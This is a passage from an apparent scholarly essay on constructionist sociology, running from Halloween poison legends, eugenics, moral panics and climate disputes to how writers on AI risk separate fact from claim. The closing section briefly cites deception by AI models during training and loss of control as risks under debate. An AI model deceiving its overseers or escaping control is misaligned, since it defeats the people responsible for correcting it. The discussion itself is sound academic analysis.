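The belief also has a simpler explanation than social fears. People read in respectable newspapers that strangers had hurt children, and believed it. A parent who saw the first report about the Detroit boy and missed the correction had fairly good evidence, even though the report was false, and need not have been under any particular social strain. Showing that a belief is false does not show that anxiety produced it, because people also acquire false beliefs by trusting sources that are usually right.

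The rival explanation does not explain why newspapers printed such stories, or why more of them appeared in some years than in others. The Independent gives 1970, 1971 and 1982 as the peak years. The Detroit death probably contributed to the first two peaks. A few weeks before Halloween in 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, that someone had laced with cyanide. Parents who inspected sweets that October were generalising from an actual crime, although it involved medicine sold in shops. An explanation that mentioned only anxiety about children would miss this.

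The legend also led children to put pins in apples themselves, and newspaper reports of these pins kept it going. In the worst case, a man used the legend as cover for murdering his son. This resembles the looping effect that Hacking described for child abuse. *Social Problems and the Contextual Compromise* (Hier, 2019) summarises a similar but more general proposal by the sociologist Darin Weinberg. Once people have put together a putative condition as something to discuss and act on, it may begin to interact with the claims they make about it. To trace this interaction for Halloween, an analyst would have to know which pins were hoaxes, so explaining the legend depends on first checking the claims.

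### A campaign to confine "feeble-minded" women

In other cases an analyst can explain a claim by its setting without checking whether it is true. In 1992 the criminologist Nicole Hahn Rafter published a study in the journal *Social Problems* of the first campaign in the United States for eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. The campaign began in New York in the 1870s under Josephine Shaw Lowell, a charity reformer, who held that "feeble-minded" women were passing on poverty and vice to their children. She wanted the state to confine such women during their childbearing years, and in 1878 New York opened an asylum for this purpose in the town of Newark.

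Rafter related Lowell's claims to the society Lowell lived in, including what people of her class believed about heredity and about the conduct of poor women. Rafter did not need to establish whether the women in the asylum had a hereditary defect. That would hardly have been possible a century later, and officials could label a woman "feeble-minded" mainly because she had an illegitimate child.

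The sociologist Ronald Troyer replied in the same issue with *Some Consequences of Contextual Constructionism*. Troyer objected that an analyst who brings in context moves away from claims-making and back towards the objectivism that Spector and Kitsuse had rejected. Rafter answered with *Some Consequences of Strict Constructionism*, arguing that strict constructionism has drawbacks as well.

This case shows the drawbacks of studying only the claims. A sociologist confined to the words of the campaign could quote Lowell's reports, list the remedies she proposed, and show how reformers used *The Jukes*, Richard Dugdale's 1877 study of a New York family with many paupers and criminals. But Lowell had no reason to explain why a respectable widow could speak with authority about the morals of poor women, because her readers already knew. People making claims seldom state what everybody takes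 for granted, so a reader in another century needs someone to explain it.

Troyer's worry is still partly justified, because the context of a claim can overlap with its subject. Suppose a historian writes, as background, that the depression of the 1870s had made poverty in New York worse, and that legislators were therefore ready to listen to Lowell. Lowell wanted people to accept her account of whether and why poverty was growing, so the historian would be explaining her claims by partly agreeing with them. Saying that Lowell sat on the State Board of Charities, which gave her access to poorhouses and legislators, avoids this problem.

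Under Kitsuse's rule, analysts suspend judgement only about what the participants are complaining of. An analyst of Lowell's campaign would therefore suspend judgement about the condition of the poor but not about the existence of the Board of Charities. Ibarra and Adorjan add that Kitsuse never ruled out context and used it throughout his own work. With colleagues he studied the Japanese concern about *kikokushijo*, children who had returned from living abroad, and gave Japan's national and institutional setting a central place.

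Nichols (2015), in *Contextual Understanding in Constructionism*, goes further and finds it strange that the debate took place. Spector and Kitsuse's book shows they were well aware of the intellectual and professional setting in which they wrote, so they were arguably contextual constructionists themselves. If Nichols, Ibarra and Adorjan are right, the two camps have little left to argue about except whether to check claims. Strict constructionists could accept most of Rafter's study, but they would have to reject Best's search for dead children.

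This reading narrows the dispute but leaves some disagreement about context. Ibarra and Adorjan praise Jenness's study of COYOTE for attending to the context that the participants themselves experienced as relevant. Rafter's approach also allows context that the participants could not see or would have denied. Lowell would probably have said that she was acting on scientific evidence and concern for the unfortunate, not on the assumptions of her class. A sociologist who attributes her actions to those assumptions is again claiming to know better than the speaker, and needs independent evidence, such as showing that reformers judged rich and poor women differently for the same behaviour.

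### Which context?

"Context" can mean different things, and Nichols thinks sociologists have paid too little attention to this. It may be the rest of a conversation, the hall in which a protest takes place, the laws under which people protest, or an era such as the Cold War. These settings are nested, so anyone making a public claim acts in several at once. Participants also have their own ideas about the setting. During the 1993 siege at Waco, Texas, the police seem to have thought they were dealing with a growing movement of armed groups hostile to the government, while members of the religious community inside thought they were living in the last days of the world. Nichols believes this difference probably contributed to the deaths of more than seventy people.

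Opponents may disagree about the social context as much as about the problem. In Nichols's example, Americans who defend abortion rights tend to see a patriarchal society and a continuing struggle for civil rights, while their opponents see an age of growing materialism and broken families. A sociologist who explains the anti-abortion movement as a reaction by a patriarchal society has adopted one side's account of the context. Nichols suspects this happens often. He notes that sociologists like to criticise other people for inventing "folk devils", meaning groups to blame and fear, while filling their own descriptions of context with neoliberals and corporate lobbyists.

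Nichols also finds an inconsistency in constructionist research generally. Analysts carefully describe social problems as the result of people's definitions, but treat racism, the economy or the political climate as "simply there". Woolgar had earlier made the same complaint about interests, and Nichols cites Woolgar and Pawluch for it. He recommends that analysts first examine the participants' idea of the context, then examine their own assumptions in the same way. This is sensible advice, but following it won't show an analyst which of two well-examined contexts explains the claim.

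Choosing among contexts is difficult because there are so many. A statistician can compare several possible causes and drop those that make no difference, but Nichols knows of no agreed procedure for doing this with contexts. In the studies he looked at, researchers typically used zero to three. Craig Reinarman and Harry Levine, for instance, attributed the American war on drugs in the 1980s to the rise of the political right and competition between the parties, but did not say why they left out other contexts. Nichols suggests that the growing availability of drugs, including the pharmaceutical industry's many new products, might have belonged in their account.

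Nichols's own examples show how hard it is to tell a good contextual explanation from a merely plausible one. He writes that after a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, calls for gun control found a better reception and Congress passed the Brady Bill, which required background checks. But Congress passed the bill in 1993, and twelve years is a long time for a favourable mood to last. A full explanation would have to include the election of a new president and a long campaign by the family of James Brady, whom the gunman had also wounded. His other example is stronger. Congress created a federal agency for airport security about ten weeks after the attacks of September 2001, under a president who had wanted a smaller government. The short interval and the president's earlier preference make it hard to think of another cause.

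Nichols's study of American complaints about Japan uses a change in setting as a kind of test. During the Cold War, officials in Washington played down complaints that Japan traded unfairly because they needed Japan as an ally. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the same officials made such complaints themselves. If claims change soon after the setting does, that is much better evidence of the setting's influence than if the setting had been there all along. But the argument works only if Japan's trade practices did not get much worse at about the same time. Nichols would need trade figures to show that, and a strict constructionist could not use them. Explaining claims by their context may therefore still require the analyst to check the condition the claims describe.

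### Judging a reaction excessive

Sociologists who study moral panics want to go beyond saying that a claim was false or that its setting encouraged it. A moral panic is an outburst of public alarm about a group or activity that people see as a threat to society. Stanley Cohen made the term famous in 1972 with a book about the British reaction to fights between groups of young people at seaside resorts. Ibarra and Adorjan observe that scholars in this tradition often describe the reaction as disproportionate. They mention Barry Glassner's book *The Culture of Fear*. Glassner promises in the subtitle to explain why Americans are afraid of the wrong things, which requires him to know what the right things are.

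Best could conclude that Halloween murderers were at most very rare without deciding how worried a parent should be. To call the worry disproportionate, he would have needed three further pieces of information:

- how serious the threat was
- how large the reaction was
- how much reaction a threat of that size deserves

Sociologists can sometimes find the first two in records and surveys. The third is partly a value judgement, so people can disagree about it even when they agree on all the figures.

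Halloween should be an easy case, since the threat from strangers was close to nothing. In a 2011 poll, 24 per cent of parents with young children had concerns about poisoned treats, but "concerns" might mean lying awake or just glancing at a wrapper, which takes almost no effort. Even the sceptical police commander told parents to keep inspecting sweets, for reasons of hygiene. The hospital X-rays were a clearer waste. The Los Angeles Times reported that they were costing millions of dollars across the country, and they missed most of what they were supposed to find.

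Comparing the danger with another one gives a firmer standard. Michigan Public reports that more child pedestrians die on Halloween than on any other day of the year. A town that paid for candy X-rays but not for extra crossing guards was protecting children from the smaller danger. This conclusion doesn't depend on how much the town should spend on either measure, as long as both have the same purpose. Parents who feel that deliberate poisoning is worse than an accident and deserves more effort would still have to value preventing one poisoning very highly to justify the X-rays.

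Most cases are harder. Stuart Hall and four colleagues argued in *Policing the Crisis* (1978) that the British alarm about mugging in the early 1970s was a moral panic. They used crime statistics to show that the increase in mugging was less sudden and less new than newspapers and judges had claimed. In 1986 the sociologist P. A. J. Waddington objected that they had no criterion for a proportionate reaction. A given percentage rise in robberies doesn't determine how much newspaper coverage or prison sentences ought to rise. Waddington thought that without a criterion, the word "panic" mostly expresses the author's disapproval.

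The objection is a good one, but it applies to some uses of the term more than others. Erich Goode, whose work on marijuana avoided judging the drug, and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later proposed several signs of disproportion. These include claimants exaggerating or inventing figures, the public worrying far more about one condition than about another that does at least as much harm, and concern increasing when the condition has not become worse. These signs make the judgement less arbitrary, but each needs evidence about conditions. The third is the same constancy premise, stated openly, and is only as reliable as the records that support it. Exaggerated figures are also an imperfect sign, since campaigners can inflate the numbers for a danger that deserves more attention than it gets.

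Counting past victims is of little use for assessing a danger that people expect but have not yet experienced. The absence of cases made Best's argument strong because the supposed murderers had decades of Halloweens in which to act. It would be much weaker evidence about a bridge that engineers expected to collapse. A sociologist would need to know the chance of collapse and the number of people likely to be on the bridge, and would have to get both from engineers.

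Disproportion can also be the wrong criticism. Suppose Lowell had been right that some women were likely to have children who would be poor. Her campaign might then have been in proportion to the cost of poor relief, but the state would still have been locking up women who had committed no crime. People who object to this are objecting to how the women were treated, not to the level of alarm. Ibarra and Adorjan call the purpose of moral panic research laudable, because researchers want to keep fear from dictating policy. They also warn that an analyst who debunks some claims ends up supporting others.

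### Conditions as causes

Even contextual studies often don't use the condition itself to explain the claims about it. Best had no reason to do so in the Halloween study, since murders that did not happen could not have caused the fear. But a sociologist who studies public concern about homelessness needs to consider whether people became concerned because they saw more people sleeping in the street.

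Jarrett Thibodeaux complained in 2014 that constructionists leave conditions out in this way even when they attend to context. "Social conditions must be brought back in", he wrote. According to Hier, Thibodeaux wanted sociologists to compare when claims appear and how prominent they become, and to ask how political, economic and other conditions affect this, but not to return to objectivism. Sociologists would no longer need to separate a condition from people's interpretation of it first, because they would be studying how conditions influence claims.

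Most constructionists have settled on the assumption that people make claims within objective social and material conditions. Hier calls this the "contextual compromise" and is sceptical of it. He thinks it rests on a misunderstanding of what "subjective" and "objective" meant in phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that Berger and Luckmann drew on. His objection is to the theory behind contextual research more than to Thibodeaux's practical point, which a sociologist could accept without having a view on phenomenology.

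Constructionists tend to choose cases in which concern and condition do not match, such as a war on drugs during a decline in drug use or a fear of poisoners who do not exist. They have less reason to write about a town that began to worry about floods after a flood, so their cases can't show how often concern grows because a condition has got worse. Someone who read only the published case studies could easily conclude that conditions have little effect on concern.

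Comparing cases could correct this impression. Best has urged constructionists to move beyond case studies and notes that the great majority of their work deals with a single case. Among the few exceptions he mentions is Cynthia Bogard's study of how people in Washington and New York constructed homelessness differently. With only two cities, a difference in claims could come from the number of homeless people, the mayor, the newspapers or the weather. A sociologist comparing fifty cities could see whether concern tends to be greater where more people are homeless, and how much it still varies between cities with similar numbers. Campaigners and the press might explain some of that remaining variation.

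Such a study would need a count of the homeless in each city, and cities count them differently. One may include families staying with relatives, while another includes only people in shelters and on the street. A city where campaigners have been successful may also count more carefully, which would make its higher figure a result of concern rather than the cause. The sociologist would have to choose one definition, apply it everywhere and correct for the quality of the counting before comparing the cities. Campaigners in some of the fifty cities would dispute the result, and the sociologist would have to defend it as one expert on homelessness among others.

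## Climate change and neutrality where experts agree

Sociologists can learn to count homeless people, but they have to rely on other scientists to find out whether the planet is warming. For strict constructionists this should make no difference, since they can study the claims of climate scientists, oil companies and campaigners without judging them. In practice, climate change has made this stance harder to maintain than marijuana or Stockholm syndrome did, because one side benefits whenever someone with authority declines to judge the dispute.

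### When neutrality looks like support

Some climate scientists understood the method well. Stephen Schneider (2001) wrote that a social consensus that people can fly by flapping their arms would not save anyone who jumped off a skyscraper, and that no decree about the climate could change future temperatures. But he did not think most constructionists denied this, since they use agnosticism only as a method.

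Readers may accept this and still take the result as an expression of doubt. Weinberg (2018), in *La costruzione sociale e la teoria dei problemi sociali*, recalls David Bloor's observation that people usually point out a gap between a description and the thing described in order to discredit the description. If a sociologist writes that scientists "constructed" global warming and explains their agreement by grants and careers, most readers will suppose that the evidence was weak. A study that treats several thousand climate scientists and a few paid lobbyists alike, as two groups of claims-makers, similarly helps the lobbyists, as a newspaper does when it gives each side the same space.

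Careful wording doesn't solve this. "Climate denial" implies that warming is real, so a strict constructionist would have to write about "people who reject claims of warming", much as Prudence Rains recommended for mental illness. Many environmentalists would regard that phrase as a concession to the other side.

In the early 1990s the American environmental sociologist Frederick Buttel and several colleagues argued that scientists' agreement about the greenhouse effect went further than their data supported. They attributed the idea's appeal partly to its usefulness to environmental groups, which could use it to link energy saving, forest protection and other goals. This broke strict constructionism's rule of neutrality, because calling the data insufficient is a judgement about the climate. But someone who has explained a belief at length without mentioning the evidence for it can easily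 make this mistake. Buttel later moved away from constructionism, partly because he feared hindering environmental reform, according to a textbook passage reposted in Teachmint's notes on environmental sociology.

Critics of such work within environmental sociology are known as realists because they want sociologists to start from the actual state of the environment. In 1978, William Catton and Riley Dunlap called for a "new ecological paradigm" that would treat societies as dependent on nature, and in the 1990s Raymond Murphy complained of a sociology written as if nature did not matter. *Against the Social Construction of Nature and Wilderness* makes a similar charge about the loss of species, accusing constructionists of failing to take the scientific record seriously and of turning attention from the crisis to how people talk about it. A study of speeches about forests does not show how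 the forests are doing, but biologists study that, and sociological work on speeches is unlikely to have stopped them.

A more serious accusation is that constructionists gave arguments to the people who deny climate change. By 2004 even Latour was worrying publicly that deniers had borrowed his kind of criticism. Demeritt (2006) describes a speech in which the American senator James Inhofe called climate change a "hoax" and promised to make decisions "not on a political agenda, but on sound science". The speech gives some reason to doubt the accusation, because a politician who had learned from constructionists would presumably have said that all science is political. Inhofe relied on the older idea that real science is free of politics, and accused environmentalists of abandoning it. One speech can't show where deniers in general get their arguments, but it suggests they could have made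 their case without sociology.

The realists have a better argument about sociologists' own explanations. Climate scientists say they came to agree because of measurements. An analyst who must not use any facts about the climate has to explain their agreement by other causes, and so may leave out the main one.

### Doubting only some of the facts

Burningham and Cooper (1999), in *Being Constructive*, replied that the realists were attacking a position few researchers held. Realists described constructionists as denying that environmental problems exist, but most empirical studies took a "mild" approach. In Puddephatt's summary, researchers who take this approach leave only certain facts open to doubt. For example, they might accept that the climate is warming and study why governments chose carbon markets over rationing.

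Burningham and Cooper thought realists had misrepresented the more radical constructionists too. These constructionists treat moral and political claims as topics to study and make none of their own, which is different from saying the environment is fine. Social critics can still use their work. Other constructionists openly write as environmentalists. Burningham and Cooper suspected that many realists had assumed there was only one proper way for a sociologist to be politically engaged.

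This is a good defence of the published studies, but it is awkward for constructionist theory. A researcher who accepts the warming but questions the government's reasons has drawn the kind of line that Woolgar and Pawluch described. Mild constructionists therefore answer the realists by admitting to ontological gerrymandering. Strict constructionists can try to avoid the gerrymandering, but then the realists' criticism applies to them in full. The mild position seems better, because its supporters can say openly where they have drawn the line. They still need a reason for drawing it there, or they may simply doubt the claims of people they dislike, such as oil companies, and accept those of people they admire.

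### The charge of political uselessness

Ricardo Dello Buono made a broader complaint. In his 2015 presidential address to the Society for the Study of Social Problems, the American association in which constructionism had developed, he argued for moving beyond constructionism. Two years earlier he had written of its "docile and politically useless attitude of detached reflexivity". He thought that agnostics could say nothing about the structure of modern capitalism and so could not help change it. By this standard, a sociologist who catalogues the oil industry's arguments has done nothing about the industry's power.

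Pawluch takes nearly the opposite view. She thinks the main benefit of being "stricter" is staying out of political causes. Michael Adorjan, who worked with her on Stockholm syndrome, also sees a public benefit, since an even-handed map of the arguments may help people understand their opponents. An official who wants to build a wind farm near an oil town would find such a map useful. She already knows that the planet is warming, but may not know whether the residents are worried about their jobs, the view or the government. This answers the charge of uselessness, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks the town's main problem is that the oil company has misled it, because the map would include that accusation without supporting it.

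Puddephatt also disagrees with Dello Buono. He argues that Dello Buono's Marxism leads him to assume from the start that reformists and defenders of the status quo are deluded, which gives him no reason to listen to them. Puddephatt has no objection to studying material conditions, but he wants sociologists who make political proposals to hear all the parties first, including those on the right.

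Woolgar denies that agnosticism is neutral. He describes it as resistance to whichever definition is dominant, including the one that supports the status quo. He says this takes courage, and calls it "far more radical than mere (conventional) politics". The argument works well for some definitions of climate change. If a fuel company presents warming as a matter of consumers' choices, a sociologist can show, without questioning temperature measurements, that it could equally be presented as a matter of what companies sell.

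But Woolgar's principle applies to every dominant definition, including the dominant view among climate scientists that people are heating the planet. He stresses that resisting a view does not mean supporting any particular alternative. A lobbyist paid to delay a carbon tax, however, doesn't need an alternative, because continuing doubt is enough to delay it. Woolgar's agnostic and the lobbyist have quite different motives, but on this question they would ask the public for much the same thing.

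### Earthquakes in Texas

Puddephatt's rule from the Stockholm case is that sociologists should suspend judgement where the relevant experts are in real dispute, and accept what those experts have settled. He based it on the work of Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch, who stayed neutral about scientific disputes because they lacked the expertise to decide between the rival camps.

Under the rule, sociologists can accept that the climate is changing and that people are causing it, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has concluded. They would remain neutral about which climate models are most accurate, or how much of the change people cause, as long as specialists disagree.

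According to Puddephatt, Burningham and Cooper had already argued that agnosticism may be the more ethical choice while a scientific dispute continues. A sociologist who takes a firm side on genetically modified food, for instance, could turn out to be wrong. Early evidence can mislead. In the nineteenth century, some of Félix Pouchet's experiments produced growth in test tubes, as expected if life could arise spontaneously. An observer could reasonably have sided with Pouchet on these first results, but Louis Pasteur later persuaded most scientists that the tubes had been contaminated.

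Puddephatt's main illustration is a 2017 study by the sociologist Jerry Williams of fracking in Texas. Companies frack a well by pumping in fluid at high pressure, which cracks the rock and releases oil or gas. Williams's case involved three statements:

- Fracking had increased in Texas.
- Earthquakes had increased over the same period.
- The fracking had caused the earthquakes.

According to Puddephatt, everyone agreed on the first two, so Williams could accept them, but many people disagreed about the third. Williams suspended judgement on it and asked why ordinary people saw it so differently. He found that the main division was between people with religious and economic outlooks and those with scientific and environmental ones.

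The rule avoids unnecessary doubt here, because a strict constructionist would have had to be careful about the number of earthquakes even though nobody in the dispute questioned it. Agreement is not always a safe guide, since a state that installs more seismometers will record more small earthquakes even if the ground is no more active. But residents felt many of the Texas earthquakes, so those were not just a result of better instruments.

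Seismologists have since answered much of the third question. They attribute most of the increase to the oil and gas industry, though fracking itself is usually not the main cause. Wells bring up large amounts of salty water along with oil and gas. Companies dispose of this water by injecting it deep underground, where it can raise the pressure on old faults until they slip. In parts of West Texas, fracking has also set off earthquakes directly. In 2021 the Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator, suspended deep injection in an area near Midland after a series of earthquakes.

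These findings are compatible with Williams's description of how Texans divided, but they make it harder to explain everyone's views in the same way. Some people who blamed the industry in 2017 may have done so because they disliked oil companies, and others because they had read what seismologists were publishing. An account based only on outlooks would miss that the second group was following the evidence. The findings also show that the question was badly worded. A company spokesman who said that fracking did not cause most of the earthquakes would have been correct, but would have misled anyone who took this to mean the industry was not responsible.

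Puddephatt wrote in 2021 that scientists had not yet had time to show that the connection was more than a coincidence. But by 2015, seismologists at Southern Methodist University in Dallas and their colleagues had concluded that the industry's handling of salty water had most likely caused a series of earthquakes near the town of Azle, and more evidence had appeared by 2021. This timing is more troubling for the rule because sociologists who follow it need to know where the experts stand, and an outsider can easily think a dispute is still open after most specialists have made up their minds.

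### Whose disagreement counts

Puddephatt words his rule in two ways, which lead to different conclusions about climate change. In one passage, he ties agnosticism to how controversial an idea is and whether people are putting energy into the disagreement. In others, he refers to what scientists have agreed on. Fossil-fuel companies and conservative think tanks in the United States spent heavily for decades to cast doubt on climate science. Under the first wording, this spending would be enough to make global warming an open question, and anyone with a large budget could force sociologists to be neutral. Puddephatt clearly doesn't want this, because he accepts the panel's main conclusion, so the rule has to be about disputes among experts.

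Sociologists then need to recognise when interested parties are keeping a dispute alive, and the money behind it is not enough to go on. Puddephatt mentions that drug companies warned that temporarily lifting the patents on covid-19 vaccines would endanger production and safety. He thinks it clear that the companies were at least partly protecting their profits. They probably were, but that doesn't establish whether a new factory could have made the vaccines safely. Likewise, an oil company's interests explain why it would pay people to question global warming. The questions were artificial because researchers had already answered them, and a sociologist has to learn that from the research. A strict constructionist can report that scientists accused the company of manufacturing doubt, but can't say that the company did it.

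Someone also has to decide who the relevant experts are. In 2015 the Railroad Commission held hearings on the earthquakes near Azle and let the companies keep injecting. The commission had its own seismologist, and the companies had engineers who knew the wells. A sociologist who counted everybody with technical training would have found a lively dispute, but much less of one among university seismologists alone. The seismologists were better placed to say what had moved the fault, but they needed the industry's figures on how much water went down each well. Residents had no training, but some of them could say exactly when their walls had cracked. Who the relevant experts are therefore depends on the precise question, and "did fracking cause the earthquakes?" combines several questions.

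A dispute is probably real if the dissenters publish measurements that other specialists have to answer, and probably not if they repeat the same objection in newspapers for years after specialists have answered it. These signs can fail, because specialists also control the journals and may ignore an outsider who is right. Collins's account of Joseph Weber's defeat shows that experts can reach agreement for poor reasons. A sociologist cannot avoid relying on specialists' judgment altogether, but can say whose opinions counted and why, so that readers can object.

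The rule also leaves the limits of expertise unclear. Puddephatt lists both the accuracy of the models and the best response to climate change as open questions. More data may eventually show which model is best, but no measurement will settle how much poor countries should pay to reduce emissions, because that depends on what people think is fair. Even if every climate scientist favoured the same tax, a sociologist would have no reason to treat its fairness as settled. This suggests that sociologists should remain agnostic about policy even after they stop being agnostic about the climate.

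### When a settled question reopens

Experts sometimes agree and are wrong. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and excess acid. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found that a bacterium caused most of them. Under Puddephatt's rule, a sociologist writing in 1975 about the popular image of the businessman with an ulcer would have accepted stress as the cause. A passing remark about stress would have been easy to correct later. But if the sociologist had argued that the public worried about ulcers because increasingly stressful work had made them more common, the whole explanation would have needed rethinking.

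Puddephatt allows for this, since he expects pragmatists to revise their views. Facts are more or less "stabilized" (a word he borrows from Latour) at different times, and a new discovery can reopen one that had seemed settled. Sociologists who follow the rule are therefore making assumptions that hold for now, and they will share the mistakes of their time, as they do in most of what they write.

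Woolgar is more suspicious of the idea that anything becomes stable. Sociologists of technology used to explain the final form of the metal bicycle partly by pointing out that makers of metal tubes lost their military market when the Franco-Prussian War ended and began to supply frames. Others objected that people still disagreed about what a bicycle is and what it is for. Woolgar likewise thinks that social problems are rarely settled for good. This is a fair warning about meanings, but it applies less well to physical causes. People may always argue over whether a bicycle is a toy or a vehicle, but they don't argue over whether it has two wheels. Climate change raises both sorts of question, and a sociologist can treat its meaning as open and its cause as settled.

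The gravitational waves announced in 2016, Puddephatt's example of a surprise, did not confirm Weber's earlier readings. The signal came from two merging black holes and was far too weak for Weber's equipment to detect, and other laboratories had failed to reproduce his results. A sociologist who accepted the physicists' verdict on Weber in 1980 would have nothing to correct today, so the example supports Puddephatt's rule better than it supports his warning about controversies.

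### Choosing assumptions for a purpose

Darin Weinberg proposes a different way of choosing what to assume. He draws on philosophers, sociologists and historians of science who have given up the search for foundations, meaning starting points that rely on no assumptions. If no inquiry has such a starting point, it makes little sense to criticise constructionists merely for making assumptions. It makes more sense to ask how well an assumption serves the inquiry, and to be ready to replace it if it serves badly. Weinberg thinks this view removes most of the opposition between subjectivism and objectivism. He wants a position between the old objectivism, which he considers worn out, and the refusal of Kitsuse's followers to let conditions have any influence on claims.

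Weinberg is less critical of the constancy premise than Woolgar and Pawluch were. One of his examples is Peter Conrad's 1975 study of hyperactivity, which assumed that adults had always known children who behaved this way but had called them disobedient or rebellious before doctors had a diagnosis. Another is Craig Reinarman and Harry Levine's comparison of alarming public statements about crack cocaine with official figures that showed a much smaller problem. Weinberg calls such demonstrations powerful when researchers do them properly, and expects constructionists to go on using them. He objects only to using an objective fact in one study and then declaring in a general theory that such facts have no place in the field.

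Weinberg finds a similar inconsistency in Ibarra and Kitsuse's revised programme. They accept that speakers, styles of argument and social settings affect how people make claims, but try to leave wider historical conditions out of the analysis. Weinberg cannot see how anyone could describe speakers and settings without treating some of those conditions as real. A strict constructionist could answer that analysts need to leave out only the condition in dispute. That answer works for a courtroom or a newspaper office, but less well for the climate, because a heatwave may be both part of the dispute and part of the setting in which a parliament debates climate change.

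Weinberg's approach is more flexible on climate change than Puddephatt's. A sociologist studying why some newspapers reported far more doubt about warming than scientists felt needs a fixed point for comparison, so it makes sense to assume that the scientists' conclusion is sound. If the same sociologist then studies how scientists came to agree, saying that they were right explains very little, since they had to find this out and some were slow to accept it. Here it helps to set the outcome aside and follow the arguments as they looked at the time, including the measurements that changed people's minds. Puddephatt's rule would treat the two studies alike, because the experts' present agreement is the same in both.

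The drawback of Weinberg's standard is that an assumption can serve an inquiry by giving the author the answer they wanted. Assuming that marijuana had not changed served Spector and Kitsuse very well, and Buttel's belief that the climate data were weak made it much easier for him to attribute the consensus to the needs of environmental groups. The standard therefore needs a further check, which is to ask how much of the conclusion would hold if the assumption were false. The newspaper study would fail this check if the planet were not warming, because the reporters who doubted it would have been right, but there is enough evidence for warming to make that risk worth taking. Buttel's explanation failed the check because the data were better than he supposed.

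## What studies of AI risk treat as fact and what as claim

Readers can apply the same check to the assumptions in studies of AI risk. AI risk here means the putative condition that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction or loss of control. It became a prominent public claim in May 2023, when the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed it.

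Sociologists who study this claim have less evidence to judge it by than those who study climate change or Halloween. There are no past extinctions to count, and specialists disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, considers the danger serious, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the same technology, has dismissed it. Under Puddephatt's rule, a sociologist would suspend judgement here. Few people who write about AI risk suspend it consistently, and they draw the line between fact and claim in different places.

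### Real and imaginary harms

Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the linguist Emily Bender replied to the statement later in 2023 with an opinion essay in Scientific American, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. They wrote that these "are the real threat of artificial intelligence". They called the danger of extinction imagined and rogue machines a fantasy.

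The contrast between real and imaginary harms conflates several distinctions. A harm can be present or future, well documented or conjectural, likely or unlikely. A shipyard worker who breathed asbestos dust in 1950 might have felt well until 1980. In 1950 the illness was in the future and few people expected it, but it was not imaginary. Anyone who calls a future harm imaginary has to show that it will not happen, or at least that nobody has good reason to expect it.

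Hanna and Bender did offer such a reason. They argued that language models write fluently without any grasp of what their words mean, and cannot reason at all. They compared the models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that answer questions at random, and dismissed as junk science the research that found intelligence in GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The premise about reasoning has since failed, because later models solve problems that plainly require it. The list of present harms doesn't depend on that premise, since a face-recognition system can get the wrong man jailed whether or not a chatbot can reason.

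Even in 2023, the premise did not fully support the essay's conclusion, because some of the feared catastrophes do not require a machine that reasons. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers used an AI system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Whether anyone could endanger humanity that way is doubtful, but the reasons for doubt concern chemistry and terrorism, not whether the software understands anything.

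Hanna and Bender never promised to be agnostic, so they were not inconsistent in taking a side. In Spector and Kitsuse's terms they were claims-makers, and a sociologist could study their essay alongside the statement it attacked. A problem arises when someone studying the dispute adopts one side's vocabulary.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, come close to avoiding this. They compare three texts: a warning of extinction by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a manifesto for faster technological progress by the investor Marc Andreessen, and the research philosophy of DAIR, Hanna's institute. They treat all three as "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared visions of a future that technology could bring about, and ask the same questions of each: what future the author expects, who wins and who loses, what science is for, and how much people can still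 choose. They conclude that all three camps are deterministic, because each presents a single future as certain unless people adopt its remedy.

Oldenburg and Papyshev apply that criticism evenly, but it is a little harsh because both predictions are conditional. MIRI predicts disaster unless governments stop the development of superintelligent machines, and DAIR predicts deeper inequality unless communities resist. A doctor who says that an infection will kill the patient unless someone treats it is not a fatalist. A critic of such a forecast has to argue that the danger is smaller than predicted, and comparing texts, as Oldenburg and Papyshev do, cannot establish that about AI.

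They stop being even-handed when they turn to policy. They credit Britain's AI Security Institute with covering both "speculative future threats", such as deception by AI models and loss of control, and "empirically observable harms", such as the exploitation of workers. Hanna and Bender draw a similar distinction in stronger words. But when they discuss the United States shortly afterwards, they complain that its rules neglected the unpredictability of AI systems, giving "deceptive behavior during training" as an example. They therefore treat deception by AI as speculative in one paragraph and as an established problem in the next. They seem to have sorted the harms by which camp usually talks about them, without checking the evidence for each one.

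Unlike many writers, Oldenburg and Papyshev discuss an objection to their position. They want governments to learn from the observed effects of AI, and critics may reply that nobody can observe a final catastrophe until it is too late to learn from it. They answer that their approach has a place for precaution, and that nuclear regulators improved their rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island. They then concede that those accidents left people alive to write new rules, and leave open whether the comparison holds. Their recommendation depends heavily on the answer, because learning from experience is sensible if AI systems fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, but useless against a failure that comes without warning and cannot be reversed.

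### Futures that nobody can disprove

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for the unstated assumptions in academic work on AI risk, an aim close to Woolgar and Pawluch's. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of scholarly publications. After removing duplicates they had 188 works, which they narrowed to 81 papers that dealt mainly with existential risk from AI. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

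Bareis and his colleagues criticise many authors for defining AI by comparing it with people, and some for writing as though machine consciousness were only a matter of time. Others attached exact numbers to events that nobody has observed. One paper estimated that a certain type of AI system could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. They argue that such figures make guesswork look objective and turn authors into "experts". Almost none of the papers discussed the supply of chips, the cost of data centres or who owns them.

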